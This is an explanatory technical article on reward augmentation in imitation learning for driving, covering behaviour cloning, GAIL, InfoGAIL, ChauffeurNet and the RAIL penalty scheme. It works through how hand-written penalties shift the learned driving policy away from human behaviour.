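# Reward augmentation in imitation learning for driving: adding rules by hand and the distortions this can cause

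## Imitation learning for driving and why rules are added to it

Imitation learning trains a computer to drive by having it copy recorded human driving. Engineers use it to plan the path of a self-driving car and to control the simulated traffic in which developers test one. Because people seldom crash, the recordings contain few dangerous situations, and the computer learns to handle these less well than ordinary driving. Reward augmentation is one way to address this. The designer writes a few driving rules by hand, such as a penalty for hitting another car or leaving the road, and adds them to the training objective.

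### States, actions, policies and rewards

In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to get past slow traffic on a highway. The state is what the software knows at one moment, here the car's position, speed and offset from the lane centre, and the relative positions and speeds of up to four nearby vehicles. The action is one of nine combinations of accelerating, holding speed or slowing with steering left, straight or right. The policy is the learned function from state to action (in many other systems it outputs a planned path instead). The reward is a number that scores each step. Here, a car driving straight in the centre of its lane scores about 0.97 per step at the target speed of 15 m/s and about 0.16 when stuck at 10 m/s, while an accident scores −10.

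Reinforcement learning lets the policy try actions in a simulator and adjusts it to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. When Zhang and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward alone, the policy learned to follow the slow cars and never overtook them in testing. To overtake, it first had to drop back, which initially loses reward.

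Syed and Schapire (2012) point out in *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior* that people usually write the reward function by hand and then tweak it until the behaviour looks right, so "it is misleading to treat the reward function as necessarily correct". Imitation learning instead uses demonstrations, in this case recorded human driving, to define good behaviour.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

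Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. For each recorded situation, training compares the policy's action with the human's and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. The networks have grown deeper, but *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that the supervised training method has not changed.

A policy's occupancy measure records how often it visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. Cloning is weak because it trains the policy on states drawn from the human driver's occupancy measure, but the finished policy has to handle states drawn from its own. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard name for this mismatch, covariate shift. If a cloned policy steers slightly too far right, the car ends up nearer the kerb than the recorded drivers usually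 were. The policy has less data for that position, so its next prediction will probably be worse, and the car drifts further.

*DriveMLP* (2026) gives the usual worst-case bound on how far the policy's total performance can fall below the human's. The bound is 2T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the policy's error per step on the human's states. It grows with the square of T because the policy can make an error at any of the T steps, and each error can worsen all the steps that remain. Doubling the length of the drive can therefore quadruple the loss. A policy that can recover from its errors will do far better.

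In practice, small errors compound in situations where the policy has not learned to correct them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a public dataset of 45 minutes of traffic on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. Their cloned policies matched human paths competitively over short horizons, then accumulated error. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading current driving models on turns. Inside a junction, one model's planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's recorded positions, and on 12% when it drove on from its own. Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry, toward whichever side was worse for the model, made three models fail roughly a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise passed. On straight road, however, most models steered a drifting car back into place.

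None of this appears in an open-loop test, which compares each plan with the recording and never lets the car act on it. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. A common open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance between the policy's path and the recorded human path. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) notes that a low error on held-out recordings is necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

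Closed-loop tests also have a weakness. Many simulators use log replay, in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths and do not react. If the policy brakes where the original driver did not, the recorded car behind may hit it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues included a rule-based driver that should never collide, but it collided about as often as their best learned policy. They suspected that the unresponsive traffic was the cause.

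### Adversarial imitation

One remedy for compounding error, called DAgger, has an expert label the states that the policy reaches by itself, so an expert must be available during training. Adversarial imitation needs only the recordings and a simulator. Its best-known form is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016.

It works as a contest between two networks. The policy drives in the simulator and produces pairs of states and actions. A second network, the critic (many papers call it the discriminator), receives a mixture of these pairs and human ones, and learns to score the human pairs high and the policy's pairs low. The policy then takes the critic's score as its reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to score higher. The two steps alternate. If training goes well, the critic can no longer separate the two sources,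 and the policy's occupancy measure has come close to the human one. ("Critic" has a second meaning in reinforcement learning, a network that estimates future reward, and the joint training method BC-SAC uses the word in that sense.)

The policy practises in states reached by its own driving, so training corrects drift. When a car wanders toward the kerb, it produces state-action pairs that no human produced, and its score drops. In the highway experiments, only the GAIL policies and the rule-based driver stayed on the road for extended stretches. The advantage shrank when one policy drove many cars at once. A policy trained as the only controlled car among replayed ones got worse quickly as it took over more vehicles, because its neighbours no longer moved as they had in the recordings.

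### What the recordings leave out

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a planner at the self-driving company Waymo on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. Cloning alone gave a policy that could get stuck behind or hit a car parked on a narrow street, even when there was room to pass. The data contained no real collisions, so it showed how to avoid them only implicitly, and Bansal and colleagues did not expect a policy to generalise from such indirect evidence.

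More recent systems have a similar gap. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examined the imitation-trained model SimLingo in closed loop and attributed about 80% of its failed routes to collisions. The model also repeatedly encountered situations with a much shorter time to collision than those in its training data.

Adversarial imitation is better placed to discourage crashes, since the policy does crash in the simulator and the critic can learn that crashes look unlike human driving. But the critic scores resemblance to human driving without separately measuring harm. It may penalize a crash no more than an odd position in the lane, and a rare crash barely changes the average score. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) reported a result consistent with this outside driving in *RAIL*. On several simulated robot-control tasks, GAIL policies produced very poor runs more often than the experts they copied.

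Demonstrations also limit how well the policy can drive, because it learns the demonstrators' faults. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) uses both problems to make a practical case for adding rules. Writing a complete reward for driving is very hard, but listing a few things the car must not do is fairly easy.

### The imitation signal plus a weighted rule term

Reward augmentation keeps the imitation objective and adds to it:

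training objective = imitation signal + λ × rule term

The imitation signal, which may be the cloning objective or the critic's score, rewards resemblance to the demonstrations. The rule term is written by hand, for instance −1 for every step in which the car touches another vehicle and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much the rule term counts relative to the imitation signal. At zero the method is plain imitation, and at a very large value the policy will give up almost any resemblance to human driving to avoid the penalty. Li and colleagues therefore call the method a hybrid of imitation and reinforcement learning. In planners trained by cloning, the rule term can also be a loss on the predicted path, which needs no trial driving.

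What counts as success depends on how the policy is used. In simulated traffic, the policy drives the cars around the vehicle under test and should behave as people do, including their faults. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, developed Reward Augmented Imitation Learning (RAIL) for this purpose. In the Highway 101 experiments, the best GAIL policy came closer to the human data than the cloned policies did on every measure of undesirable driving except hard braking. It did worse there because it rarely took extreme actions, whereas real drivers sometimes brake hard. Avoiding hard braking would be a virtue in a car carrying passengers, but it is an error in a model of traffic. Compounding error matters in simulation too. *Flow-ERD* (2026) describes it in current traffic models, which predict each step from their own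 earlier outputs.

A vehicle planner's priority, by contrast, is to drive well, and resembling people is useful only as far as it helps with that. Bansal and colleagues added losses for overlapping with other vehicles, leaving the road and straying from the intended path. Their recordings contained no collisions, so the collision loss would soon have had nothing to penalise. To create artificial examples, they shifted the car up to half a metre along each axis and turned it up to 60° in the middle of a recorded path. They let some of the altered paths run into other cars or off the road.

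They then tested five versions of the planner in 20 closed-loop scenarios with a parked car in the way. Plain cloning, cloning with the artificial examples, and a version that added the new losses at the same weight as the imitation losses each led to a collision about half the time. Halving the imitation weight did not help. The collision rate fell to 10% only when training switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples. These results suggest that the rule was easy to write, but that the policy followed it only once imitation had less influence on training.

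The improvement had drawbacks. Behind a slow-moving car, the best version sometimes tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road. It also had a larger displacement error than plain cloning on 10,000 recorded examples, though it drove far better in closed loop. *Exploring Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving with Feedback Synthesizer and Differentiable Rasterization* (2021) describes a later planner that followed the same pattern. It used four rule losses, for obstacles, route, road and traffic signals, and also dropped the imitation losses at random.

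### Earlier versions of the idea

The combination is older than its use in self-driving cars. Syed and Schapire first presented theirs at a conference in 2007, with automated telephone agents in mind. They choose the policy π that maximises

Σ K log π + α V(π)

where K counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each state at each time, and V(π) is the total reward the policy would earn under a hand-written reward function. The first part is behaviour cloning. The second states a prior belief that the demonstrator was probably pursuing something like that reward, and α sets the strength of the belief. For telephone agents, the reward might favour states near the end of the call, since both parties want to finish. The hand-written reward serves as a rough guess about the demonstrator, and more data can overrule it.

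In *Imitation Learning with Demonstrations and Shaping Rewards*, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) used driving as their motivating example. They proposed a split that later work has largely kept, in which rules of thumb cover what nearly all good driving shares, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and demonstrations supply the particulars, such as a preferred lane or speed. Their method maximises the hand-written reward on the condition that the policy fits the demonstrations almost as well as pure imitation could, so the demonstrations take priority where the two conflict.

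They tested this on a simple simulated highway, with computer-generated experts instead of people. Penalising collisions and driving on the shoulder helped the policy predict the expert's actions in new situations, especially when there were few demonstrations. They then tried a rule that contradicted the expert, penalising all tailgating when the expert liked to tailgate small cars. Performance dropped but was still better than with imitation alone, partly because of the condition on fit. RAIL and ChauffeurNet have no such condition. Their designers choose the weights by hand or by trial, so a bad rule can pull the policy away from the demonstrations.

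### Two confusing names

RAIL also stands for Risk-Averse Imitation Learning, which Santara and colleagues introduced two years before the driving method. It adds a term to GAIL that penalises the average cost of the worst runs, roughly the worst tenth in their experiments. That cost comes from the discriminator, so the method contains no hand-written driving rules. They tested it on simulated robots, not cars.

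"Reward augmentation" can also mean using demonstrations to supplement a hand-written task reward, the reverse of its meaning here. Zhang and colleagues start with a reward for speed, lane position and safety, and add a constant bonus of 2 whenever the action in their training data came from a demonstration. They call this demonstration-guided reward augmentation. The demonstrator was a simple rule-based controller that they expected the policy to outperform.

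## Penalties inside adversarial imitation

In adversarial imitation, the policy already learns from a reward, the critic's score. To include a rule, the designer adds a penalty term to that score at every step, and the rest of the training procedure can stay the same. The size of the penalty is hard to choose because the critic's score has no natural unit and shifts as the critic and the policy improve. A penalty that dominates one critic's score may have little effect when added to another's.

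### The GAIL objective

Li and colleagues write the objective of GAIL as

min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₂ H(π)

Here π is the policy, s is a state and a is an action. D is the critic, which in this version estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the policy, so a low value means human-like driving. E_π is the expected discounted total over the policy's driving, and E_demo is the same total over the demonstrations. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its choices over more actions, and λ₂ sets its weight.

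The critic raises the expression by pushing D towards 1 on the policy's pairs and towards 0 on the human ones. The policy lowers it by choosing pairs with a small D, as if it received a reward of −log D(s, a) at each step. This reward is about 0.11 when the critic assigns a 90% probability that a pair is artificial, 0.69 at 50%, and 2.30 at 10%. On this scale, a penalty of 0.01 would hardly matter and a penalty of 1000 would swamp the other rewards.

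The best value of D for any pair is ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_demo), where ρ_π and ρ_demo are the policy's and the humans' occupancy measures at that pair. If the policy produces the pair three times as often as people do, the best D is 0.75, and if both produce it equally often, it is 0.5. When the critic is optimal everywhere, and leaving entropy aside, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical. The ideal GAIL policy therefore does everything, including hard braking, as often as the demonstrators did.

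Under this formula, the critic may also score a full-speed crash no lower than a harmless wobble. If people never produce a certain pair, the best D for it is 1, and the reward is −log 1 = 0, its lowest possible value, however dangerous the pair is.

Another weakness of the critic is that it scores state-action pairs one at a time. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the demonstrators passed another car sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Plain GAIL learned to pass on the right and then swing suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the critic, because the policy only has to match most of the individual pairs, even if no demonstrator ever drove the whole manoeuvre. A penalty applied to each step separately would also miss this, unless some step in the swing broke a rule.

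GAIL treats the simulator as a black box, so training cannot calculate how a small change in steering would alter later scores and has to rely on trial and error. This makes rules easier to write, because the rule term does not need to be a smooth function and can be a simple yes-or-no penalty for contact.

### InfoGAIL's added reward

The main purpose of InfoGAIL is to separate different ways of driving. The policy receives an extra input, a code that might come to stand for passing on the left or on the right, and training rewards driving from which another network can recover the code. Li and colleagues then add a hand-written reward:

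min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₀ η(π) − λ₁ L(π) − λ₂ H(π)

L(π) measures how well the other network can recover the code. The rule term is η(π), the expected total of a reward r(s) over the states that the policy visits, and λ₀ is its weight. The rule term is subtracted because the policy minimises the whole expression. Since r depends only on the state, it can penalise a collision or a position off the road, but hard braking only if the state includes the car's recent acceleration or actions.

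For their driving experiments they dropped the logarithms, because the original form can leave the policy with almost no gradient to learn from. The imitation part becomes E_π[D(s, a)] − E_demo[D(s, a)], where D may now be any real number. This is the Wasserstein form of the objective. To keep the critic from widening the gap without limit, training clips each of its network weights to between −0.01 and 0.01. Leaving out the code and the entropy, the policy's reward for one step is then

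−D(s, a) + λ₀ r(s)

The typical size of D now depends on the clipping range and the shape of the network. A value of λ₀ that suits one critic may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same demonstrations and rule.

The experiments used TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator. The policy took camera images and a short record of the car's speed, last two actions and damage as input, and it controlled steering, acceleration and braking. In the tests of turning and passing, the hand-written reward was a constant for every step the car survived. A collision or a departure from the lane ended the run, and the car lost all later rewards, so the reward for surviving could act as a crash penalty. With a constant of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, ending a run early can reduce the total discounted reward by up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

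Li and colleagues used a different test, without the code for driving styles, to measure how much each component contributed. A human supplied 20 drives of 500 frames each, going as fast as possible without hitting other cars. They scored each policy by the average distance it covered before a collision or the end of the run.

| Driver | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 701.83 |
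| GAIL with none of the additions | 914.45 |
| Full method without the store of earlier drives | 1031.13 |
| Full method without the added reward | 1123.89 |
| Full method with the original logarithmic objective | 1177.72 |
| Human | 1203.51 |
| Full method | 1226.68 |

The policy travelled 9% further with the added reward than without it, and 2% further than the human. When introducing the method, Li and colleagues credit this kind of improvement to a penalty for hitting other cars or leaving the road. But they describe the added reward in the experiment as encouraging the car to drive faster, so the comparison is evidence about a speed bonus rather than a safety rule.

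The distance score is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A faster car covers more ground in a run of fixed length even if it crashes no less often, so the speed bonus could have raised the score directly. A policy that only sped up would presumably have hit the other cars on the track, but the distances alone do not show how much of the score came from speed and how much from safety.

Li and colleagues tried a reward for avoiding collisions, and an appendix describes a case where they set it far too high. The car became, in their word, too "afraid" of the car in front, and it turned the wheel repeatedly to create friction and slow itself down. This kept it away from the other car, as intended, but no human demonstrator drove like that. A critic should score such weaving badly, but its score was evidently too small to outweigh the reward.

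### One policy for a whole stretch of traffic

A racing policy controls one car, but a traffic simulator has to control many, and GAIL policies trained to drive a single car among replayed ones do badly at this. Parameter-Sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), which Bhattacharyya's group published in 2018, trains many cars together with a single network. Each car still acts differently because it sees its own surroundings, and the shared policy learns from every car's experience.

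In their 2020 article, Bhattacharyya and colleagues list three simplifying assumptions behind this. All cars have the same inputs and possible actions. All drivers have the same reward function. Each driver's reward depends on the traffic situation and that driver's own action, but not on what the others do at that moment. They acknowledge that real drivers break all three. For instance, someone may want to change lanes only if the next car is staying put.

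Training many cars at once is harder than training one, because each car's surroundings change whenever the policy changes. PS-GAIL therefore starts with few controlled cars and adds 10 every 200 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, it trains with 100 cars in a shorter final phase. In tests, its path error still rose as it controlled more vehicles, but much more gradually than the error of a policy trained on one car.

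PS-GAIL still left too many collisions, departures from the road and hard stops, and RAIL adds penalties for these three things.

### How RAIL trains the policy

Bhattacharyya and colleagues start from a prohibition. They define a set U of undesirable state-action pairs and require that the policy never choose an action that falls in it. For training, they replace the prohibition with a price:

min over π, max over D: E_demo[D(s, a)] − E_π[D(s, a)] + r E_π[1_U(s, a)]

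The last factor, 1_U, is 1 for pairs in U and 0 for all others, and r is the penalty. A high D from this critic means human-like driving, the opposite of its meaning in InfoGAIL. The policy's reward for one step is D(s, a), minus the penalty if (s, a) is in U.

Suppose the critic gives human driving an average score of 0.8 per step and the policy 0.5, 2% of the policy's steps fall in U, and r is 5. The objective is then 0.8 − 0.5 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.4. For a more cautious policy that scores 0.45 but never enters U, the objective is 0.35. Training minimizes the objective, so it favors the cautious policy. With r = 1, the objective would be 0.32 for the first policy and still 0.35 for the cautious one, so training would favor the policy that sometimes breaks the rules. A finite penalty is therefore weaker than the prohibition it replaces. This matters because the paper's proof that training converges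 concerns the prohibition.

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The simulator loads a real moment from the recordings and hands the chosen cars to the shared policy. At each step, the policy outputs an acceleration and a turn rate for each car, with some randomness, and the simulator moves the cars.
2. The critic scores every state-action pair from these drives, and the program works out the penalty for each.
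3. The program pools the drives of all the cars and calculates an advantage for each action: how much better or worse things went than the policy could expect from that situation.
4. A trust-region step makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The critic trains on a mixture of human pairs and the policy's new pairs.

The trust region in step 4 is a limit on how far the policy may move in one round. The algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization, looks for a new policy that maximises

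E[(π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)) × A(o, a)]

where o is what the car observes and A is the advantage, on the condition that the average difference between the old and new action probabilities stays below a fixed bound. A huge penalty therefore cannot throw the policy a long way in one round. What it can do is dominate the direction of the step, so that nearly all the permitted change goes into avoiding penalised events and hardly any into looking human.

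Step 5 does not use the penalty directly. The critic still learns only to distinguish human pairs from the policy's pairs, so the rules affect it only by changing how the policy drives. If the penalties make cars keep oddly far from the road edge, the critic can learn to give that behavior a lower score, and the two parts of the reward then conflict.

Discounting also weakens a crash penalty's effect on the action that caused the crash, because that action usually comes well before the crash itself. The simulator runs at 10 steps per second, and PS-GAIL used a discount of 0.95 per step for most of its training. A crash penalty therefore counts at 0.95²⁰, or 36% of its size, for an action two seconds earlier, and at 8% for an action five seconds earlier. In the final phase, PS-GAIL raised the discount to 0.99, which increases these figures to 82% and 61%.

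The policy has the information it needs to foresee most penalties. Its inputs include the distances to both road edges, the gap to the car in front, and the position and speed of whatever 20 simulated laser beams hit. They also indicate whether the car is colliding with something or is out of the lane.

### The penalties

RAIL has two versions. The binary version applies a penalty only once an event has happened. The smooth version keeps the binary penalty for collisions but applies penalties for approaching the other two events.

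| Event | Binary penalty | Smooth penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | R when the distance to another vehicle is 0 | the same |
| Leaving the road | R when the car is 0.1 m or more beyond the edge | rises in a straight line to R, starting 0.5 m inside the edge |
| Hard braking | R/2 when the car slows at 3 m/s² or more | rises in a straight line from 0 at 2 m/s² to R/2 at 3 m/s² |

When several penalties apply at once, only the largest counts.

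With R = 1000, a car that is 0.2 m inside the road edge and braking at 2.5 m/s² receives no penalty in the binary version. In the smooth version, the road ramp is 0.6 m wide, running from 0.5 m inside the edge to the binary threshold 0.1 m outside it. The car is halfway along the ramp, so the road term is 500. (The description could also mean that the ramp ends at the edge itself, which would make the term 600, but it fits the first reading better.) The braking term is half of R/2, or 250. The penalty for this step is the larger term, 500.

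Because the program takes only the largest penalty, and the braking term can never exceed R/2, which is 500, a car in this position can brake as hard as it likes without increasing its penalty. If the program added the terms together, it would penalise a driver for slowing down to get out of trouble.

The ramps are used because the binary penalty gives no warning. It jumps from zero when a car is 5 cm beyond the road edge to the full amount at 10 cm, and the learner then has to identify which earlier steering error was responsible. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expected that small penalties before the event would make this easier. But the smooth version also penalizes driving that breaks no rule. A car 0.3 m inside the edge is still on the road, yet it receives a penalty of a third of R at every step it stays there. Some drivers in the recordings may well have driven that close to the edge,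 and many people brake at 2.5 m/s² from time to time.

The penalties treat hard braking as half as bad as a collision, but per time step rather than per event. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² takes 3.3 seconds to stop, which is 33 steps at R/2 each, or about 17R before discounting. The penalty for a collision is R for each step in which the cars touch, so a short collision would receive a smaller total penalty than the emergency stop that prevents it. Whether this ever affected the policy depends on how long cars stayed in contact in the simulator and on how the critic scored what followed, and neither article reports this.

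A policy can avoid both penalties by leaving more room ahead. From 20 m/s, a car that brakes just below the 3 m/s² threshold needs about 67 m to stop, compared with 33 m at 6 m/s². The braking penalty can therefore also affect following distances, although no penalty is based on them directly.

Every car involved in a collision receives a penalty of R, whoever caused it. A driver who slows down sensibly and gets hit from behind receives the same penalty as the one who was following too closely. Because all the cars share one network, both penalties affect the same policy, and training must average over many collisions to isolate the behaviour that caused them.

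### How much a penalty of 2000 weighs

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried values of R from 0, which makes RAIL the same as PS-GAIL, to 5000. They chose 2000 for the binary version and 1000 for the smooth one. They do not explain the difference, but a lower value makes sense for the smooth version because its ramps apply on many more steps.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the critic's score. In the 2020 article, Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that PS-GAIL rescales the critic's rewards to a mean of zero and a variance of one before the policy update. Neither article explains how a penalty of 2000 is combined with rewards of that size. The RAIL paper's repository, *ngsim_env*, supplies the driving environment and takes its GAIL code from *HGAIL*, a separate package from the same Stanford laboratory, SISL. Neither package's introductory page gives the rule for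 combining the two rewards.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on whether the program subtracts it before or after rescaling the critic's rewards. If the program rescales first and then subtracts 2000, one penalised step lowers the total reward by 2,000 standard deviations of the critic's score. In a 20-second drive of 200 steps, the car would have to score ten standard deviations better on every step to make up for it. That is practically impossible, so the penalty would work almost as a prohibition. If the program subtracts first and then rescales, the penalty's relative size depends on the spread of the critic's raw output. With a raw standard deviation of 500, the same penalty would equal only four standard deviations.

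Anyone who wants to reuse RAIL would therefore have to measure the spread of their own critic's rewards at the point where the penalty is applied and search for R again, rather than copy the value 2000.

### The highway test

The test used the recordings from US Highway 101, which cover about 640 m of road with five main lanes and a sixth for entering and leaving. The policies trained on the first 15 minutes, and the starting scenes for the final tests came from the remaining 30. In each scene, learned policies controlled 100 vehicles for 20 seconds, making ten decisions per second. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared both versions of RAIL with PS-GAIL on three kinds of measure.

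They measured path error by comparing each controlled car with the human-driven car it had replaced, in position, speed and offset within the lane. RAIL had lower errors than PS-GAIL throughout the 20 seconds, and the smooth version had the lowest. Nothing in the penalties refers to the human path, but they may well have brought the cars closer to it by preventing collisions and off-road driving. A car that hits its neighbour or runs off the road is soon far from where the human was, and with 100 controlled cars close together it can push others off course too. In ChauffeurNet the added rules increased the displacement error, but that error came from single plans on recorded examples, whereas the RAIL error built up over a closed-loop drive.

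Collisions, time off the road and hard braking also fell below the PS-GAIL level. In the smooth version, time off the road and hard braking fell by a large amount. So the penalties worked as intended, at least in the selected policies. These results are weaker evidence of realism, since a policy that never brakes hard would incur no hard-braking penalty and still be a poor model of human drivers.

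Bhattacharyya and colleagues also measured behaviour that the penalties don't cover. RAIL came closer to the human data than PS-GAIL did on lane changes per vehicle, the average time gap to the vehicle in front, and the distribution of speeds across all cars. If the penalties had produced overly cautious driving, with cars moving very slowly and never changing lanes, these measures should have shown it.

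Time gaps and lane changes are not fully independent of the penalties, though. A driver who wants to avoid both collisions and hard braking has to leave a longer gap, so the braking rule indirectly affects the time gap. Lane changes can cause collisions, so the collision rule affects those. If PS-GAIL's cars followed too closely or changed lanes too often, the penalties would have corrected this, but if the cars were already too cautious, the penalties could have made them more so. Averages can also match when the behavior of individual cars does not, for example when half the cars change lanes too often and the other half too seldom.

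Both articles present these results as plots, without a table of values. The plots support the ranking of the methods, but readers cannot tell from them exactly how many collisions the penalties prevented or how much of the remaining gap to human driving the penalties closed.

How the policies were selected also limits the comparison. For each setting, Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained three policies and kept the one that did best in 10,000 drives in the training environment. Results of adversarial training can vary considerably between runs, and we can't tell from the best of three how a typical run behaves. If results are normally distributed, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

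The search over R may also have favored RAIL. Each value of R had its own three policies. If the search covered five values, RAIL's entry was the best of fifteen, which on the same assumption would lie about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean even if the value of R made no difference. The paper does not report how many values were tried or which measure was used to choose the best one. Testing on unseen scenes does not remove this advantage, since a lucky training run can produce a policy that really is better than usual. RAIL beat PS-GAIL on many measures, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the measures are related, because a policy that crashes less will tend to do better on most of them.

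The unseen scenes came from the same stretch of road as the training data, in the half hour directly after it. The results on them show that the policy had not merely memorised particular traffic situations, but they don't show whether the same penalties would help at a junction, on a bend or in free-flowing traffic.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also note that RAIL does not capture different types of driver. It uses one policy and one set of penalties for everyone, although a cautious driver and a tailgater brake hard at very different rates. The 2020 article includes a variant of InfoGAIL that infers a driver's style from the preceding few seconds. It was tested without RAIL's penalties, on an oval track with simulated drivers who were aggressive, passive, speeding or tailgating. Plain GAIL kept the four types distinct for about 10 seconds and then drifted towards an average driver, while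 the variant followed their speeds and positions more closely over 30 seconds.

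## How an added penalty changes the policy that is learned

Li and colleagues described InfoGAIL's added reward as an incentive that works "without interfering with the imitation learning process". They gave no proof, and the claim is true only in the sense that the training procedure stays the same. The learned policy usually changes, which they wanted, since a pure imitator can do no better than its demonstrator.

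Plain GAIL's loss is lowest when the policy's occupancy measure equals the human one. The loss is smooth, so a small step away from this minimum barely raises it, while the penalty falls in direct proportion to the step. If people sometimes do what the rule penalises, even a tiny penalty weight therefore moves the optimum slightly away from human driving. If they never do it, human driving already minimises both terms, and the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged.

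### RAIL's convergence theorem

Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that, under a prohibition on the undesirable set U, alternating between critic and policy converges if three conditions hold:

1. The critic and the policy are flexible enough to represent any function.
2. The critic reaches its best possible value in every round.
3. Each policy update improves the objective against that best critic while staying within the allowed set.

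Earlier papers showed that adversarial training converges without the prohibition. This result still holds when the prohibition is added, because the set of allowed occupancy measures is convex. If two occupancy measures both give zero weight to U, the set of prohibited events, then so does any mixture of them. This is true for any events the designer puts in U.

According to a footnote, "in practice, these assumptions may not exactly hold". PS-GAIL, on which RAIL builds, violates them in two ways. Bhattacharyya and colleagues train its critic for a fixed 40 passes per round, partly on driving stored from the three most recent rounds, so the critic is never exactly optimal for the current policy. The policy also draws each acceleration from a normal distribution, which gives some probability to every value, so it cannot satisfy the prohibition exactly. For example, if the mean is −1 m/s²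 and the standard deviation 0.5, braking at 3 m/s² or more is four standard deviations from the mean and still happens about 0.003% of the time.

When the conditions do hold, training ends at the allowed occupancy measure that minimises

∫∫ (ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a))² ds da

Training converges to the permitted driving behaviour closest to human driving, measured by squared distance. The two are the same only if human driving is itself permitted. The theorem guarantees that training converges, but not that the resulting behaviour is realistic.

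Sharing one network among all cars also keeps the policy from matching the demonstrations, because at best it learns an average over drivers. If one driver brakes hard in 10% of cases and another in 70% of the same cases, a shared policy that brakes hard in 40% matches neither of them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect this averaging, rather than the prohibition, to cause problems, because they assume that recorded drivers normally obey rules such as staying on the road.

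### The truncation effect

If people enter U, the policy cannot recover that part of their behaviour. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this truncation. It matters little for collisions and off-road driving, which are rare or absent in the recordings, but it matters more for hard braking, which is more common.

The clearest evidence that people brake this hard comes from earlier work with a single controlled car, although RAIL also reports a hard-braking rate for human drivers. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) counted hard brakes using the same threshold that RAIL later penalised, 3 m/s². Its best GAIL policy, which rarely took extreme actions, braked hard less often than people did. The recordings, from Highway 101 and a second Californian highway, must therefore contain instances of hard braking that fall inside RAIL's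 U. The number depends partly on how the researchers smoothed the recorded paths before calculating accelerations. A policy that obeyed the prohibition could not reproduce any of these instances, however much data it had.

The smooth version of RAIL makes U larger. In the paper's formulation, the smooth penalty falls to zero at the boundary of U, so U has to begin where the penalty starts to rise, at 2 m/s² of braking and half a metre inside the road edge. A literal ban on U would therefore also rule out moderate braking.

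The probability that a prohibition removes has to go somewhere, and where it goes depends on how training measures resemblance. Suppose that behind a slowing car people brake hard in 40% of cases, brake gently in 59% and accelerate in 1%. The designer then prohibits hard braking. The closest permitted policy is one of these:

| Measure of resemblance | Brake hard | Brake gently | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
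| Squared distance | 0% | 79% | 21% |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | 0% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Wasserstein distance | 0% | 99% | 1% |

Minimising squared distance splits the missing 40 points equally between the other two actions, so the policy accelerates towards a slowing car about a fifth of the time. Minimising KL divergence, the policy's average of log(policy probability / human probability), keeps the human ratio of 59 to 1 between those two actions. Minimising Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, shifts all 40 points to the neighbouring action, gentle braking.

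RAIL states its objective in the Wasserstein form, but the proof assumes the best critic is proportional to the difference between the two occupancy measures, which gives a squared distance instead. The theorem's end point may therefore be a poor prediction of what RAIL learns, even setting aside the three conditions.

The table covers a single decision. In a real drive, a car that brakes gently where people would have braked hard ends up closer to the car in front, which is a state people seldom reach. Prohibiting one action can therefore distort driving well outside U.

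Some penalties should barely reduce a policy's resemblance to human drivers. On straight stretches of road, Kuefler and colleagues' GAIL policy alternated between slight left and slight right turns more than people do. They suggested a hand-written penalty for this oscillation, and most of what it removed would be the policy's own error.

### A prohibition compared with a finite penalty

RAIL's training used a finite penalty instead of the prohibition. To see the difference, take a simpler case with two actions, in which people brake hard 40% of the time and gently 60%. Let q be the policy's rate of hard braking. The squared distance is (q − 0.4)² + ((1 − q) − 0.6)², or 2(q − 0.4)². With a penalty r for each hard brake, training minimises

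2(q − 0.4)² + r q

The slope of this expression is 4(q − 0.4) + r, which is zero at

q = 0.4 − r/4

A penalty of 0.4 lowers the learned policy's rate of hard braking from 40% to 30%, and a penalty of 1 lowers it to 15%. A penalty of 1.6 or more eliminates hard braking, as a prohibition would. If people brake hard at a rate p, the smallest penalty that eliminates it is 4p. A penalty of 0.2 therefore removes a habit that people show 5% of the time, but it lowers the rate of one they show 40% of the time by only five percentage points.

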